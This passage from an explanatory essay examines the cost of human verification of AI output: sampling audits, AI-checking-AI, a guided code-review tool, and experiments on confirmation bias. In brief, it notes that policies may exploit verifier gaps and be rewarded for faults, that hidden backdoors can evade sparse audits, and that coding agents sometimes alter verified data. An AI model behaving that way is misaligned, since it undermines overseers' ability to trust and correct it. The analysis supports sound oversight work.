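For a given task, this ratio doubles whenever K doubles, if nothing else changes. The cause is cheaper production and not harder checking.

### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues derived these results from equations that they did not estimate from data. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of K as given. They also treat t as a multiplier on cost, so an investment whose results take ten years to appear is very expensive to check, even if the review takes an afternoon. Under this assumption, many long-term tasks are too expensive to check, however strong the policy is.

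Human verification is also bound to look slow because of how the model defines it. Once a check becomes measurable, as when someone turns it into a unit test, it counts as execution, not verification. Human verification then includes only what machines cannot yet check. Test suites and proof checkers could therefore take over most of the checking without appearing as progress in verification.

The paper treats using AI to check AI as a trap. The cost of such checks falls as K grows, so more tasks appear to be checked. But the checker may share the policy's blind spots, so the paper's model multiplies the rate at which AI drifts from what people want by a *correlation penalty*. The paper assumes this penalty is much larger than 1.

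The outcome depends on that penalty. In the model, drift is proportional to the gap times the penalty. If AI checking cuts the gap from 40 points to 10, drift falls if the penalty is below 4 and rises if it is higher. Experiments confirm that model judges make overlapping errors, but nobody has measured this penalty, and it probably differs a lot between a proof checker and a judge from the same model family as the policy.

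A better outcome is also possible in the model. Any tool that reveals mistakes sooner, or helps an expert get more done in an hour, lowers the cost to verify. The ratio stays flat if such tools cut that cost as fast as computing cuts the cost to automate.

Firms will buy such checks only if mistakes cost them money. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will hire expert checkers in fields such as healthcare and finance, where liability makes mistakes more expensive for them, and will skip checks where the harm falls on others. Stricter liability gives firms a reason to check more but doesn't lower the cost of each check.

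### Signs of a bottleneck in science

Science is a good place to look for the gap, because AI can now produce hypotheses, analyses and papers much faster than before. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half of them reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). The scientists also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI's output.

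The survey suggests that many scientists now generate ideas faster than they can test them. It does not show that each test takes more work than before. Many hypotheses need laboratory experiments, and Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI helps less with those. The backlog could therefore grow even if checking a calculation or a program took less work than before. The survey also relies on scientists' own estimates and does not compare stronger models with weaker ones.

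In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used OpenAI's records to analyze over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. This fits the idea that experience is the scarce input. But follow-ups include requests for clarification and revision, and the messages do not show any checking the scientists did elsewhere.

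The volunteer moderators who screen submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, are under similar strain. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review at a journal or conference. It said that AI had made such papers fast and easy to write, and that its moderators lacked time to review them all.

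The new rule is good evidence that moderation had become more work than the available people could do, but not that each paper takes longer to screen. Even if screening a paper takes as long as before, it now takes more effort relative to writing one, because AI has made papers easier to write. Moderators also don't check whether a paper's results are correct, so the rule is little evidence of how much work that harder job takes.

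### Tools that help people check

AI can also save time for the people who check its work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one part of an AI system flags possible errors in a mathematical solution and another tests whether they are real, so extra computing can do some of the work before an expert reviews the solution. But *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that better models also add to the work of checking, because they produce more material with more connections between its parts and lead researchers into fields they know less well.

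Yuan and colleagues, who did the bug study, built a tool that tests this reply directly. It guides a user through a program without requiring them to read code:

1. Fixed rules translate most of the program into a restricted form of English, and a model describes the calls to software libraries.
2. A model compares the description with the user's request and looks for mismatches, such as a missing step or a choice the request left open.
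3. The tool highlights the suspicious lines and asks the user about them. The user can accept a suggested fix, keep the line or explain what they want.
4. Once the user has approved the description, automatic checks look for inputs that break the stated properties and for misused library functions.

Across two models and two benchmarks, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. However, in most of these tests a model simulated the user and had access to the reference solution, which a real user with a hard task does not have.

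The researchers also tested the tool on eight people, half of them programmers, and compared it with three other tools. It slowed users down on short tasks. On longer tasks, it produced more correct programs than the faster tools and took less time than tools with similar results. Nobody reviewed a program without a tool, so the study does not show how much time the tool saves over ordinary review.

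People had more to do with the stronger model. GPT-5.4 generated 8.8 questions per general programming task, compared with 2.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On tasks that reproduced trading strategies from finance papers, the figures were 86 and 12. With either model, between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a code change, so the extra questions were not padding. A better tool can therefore raise h by finding more decisions that only the user can make.

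Guided review is also too expensive to use on every attempt in a training run. If each answer takes 15 seconds and the user's time costs $60 an hour, answering 8.8 questions costs $2.20, more than four times the $0.50 cost of producing an outcome in the earlier examples.

### When research makes people more confident in wrong answers

Human checkers can also spend a long time on a task and add nothing. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could check an AI system's answers on subjects they did not know. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants saw the one GPT-4 preferred, with its reasoning. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and they researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them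 also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. The checking cost $17.50 per question. Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

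In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people question an older model before answering. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Participants who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

Earlier research had been more encouraging, because people working with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, so it will help less as policies improve.

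The participants were not experts, and the models were far weaker than those of late 2026. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods and that their results are little evidence about better ones. Even so, a developer should not assume that a person's verdict is correct. If possible, auditors should reach their own conclusion before they learn what the policy and the verifier decided.

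### How many audits are enough?

Because people cannot check everything, Catalini and colleagues consider sampling inevitable. Random sampling is also the simplest way to keep the human share constant. If people audit one outcome in every 1,000 and each audit costs $50, human checking costs $0.05 per outcome, no matter how strong the policy is. This matches the cost of spot checks in the first worked example.

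Constant spending on audits does not give constant protection against every kind of fault, because rarer faults need larger samples, as with the random checks in an interactive proof. If a fault occurs in a share p of accepted outcomes, people need to audit about 3/p of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. The table shows the cost of these audits if the developer wants to find the fault within 300,000 outcomes, at $50 per audit and $0.50 to produce each outcome.

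| How often the fault occurs | Audits needed | Audit cost per outcome | Relative to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $0.05 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $0.50 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5.00 | 1,000% |

A developer who keeps auditing one outcome in 1,000 will still find the rarer faults, but later. The 300 audits in the first row are spread over 300,000 outcomes, and the 30,000 audits in the last row over 30 million. In both cases, about 3,000 faulty outcomes pass before the developer has a 95% chance of having seen one. That may be acceptable if the fault is a clumsy web page, but not if it is a hidden backdoor. In training, the policy may also earn a reward for the same fault thousands of times.

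These figures assume that the auditor always recognizes the fault. A fuller formula for the cost of human checking per outcome is:

**h = 3A / (p × d × N)**

A is the cost of one audit, d is the share of faults that auditors recognize, and N is the number of outcomes before the next round of audits. If auditors recognize only half of the faults, they need twice as many audits. A developer can estimate d by including work with known faults in the audits, although planted faults may be easier to spot than a strong policy's real mistakes.

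If the error rate stays the same, a stronger policy does not by itself require more audits. Suppose a developer audits 300 accepted outcomes, makes no mistakes in the audits, and finds no faults. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted outcomes are faulty. This holds for any policy, however many outcomes it has produced, so the cost of checking per outcome falls as one round of audits covers more outcomes.

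The cost could still rise for several reasons. Stronger policies may make subtler mistakes, which lowers d, or do work that only expensive experts can judge, which raises A. Each new version of a policy may exploit different gaps in the verifier, so the developer has to audit again sooner and N falls. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that AI agents sometimes change data that someone has already verified, so audits can also go out of date within a project. If people trust the policy with more dangerous work, they will want to rule out rarer faults, so p has to be smaller.

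Cheaper production can make human checking a larger share of the cost even as the total cost falls. Suppose the cost of producing an outcome falls from $0.50 to $0.05 while human checking stays at $0.05. Human checking rises from 10% to 100% of the production cost, but the total cost per outcome falls from $0.55 to $0.10. The developer would still need ten times as many hours of auditing to produce ten times as much work.
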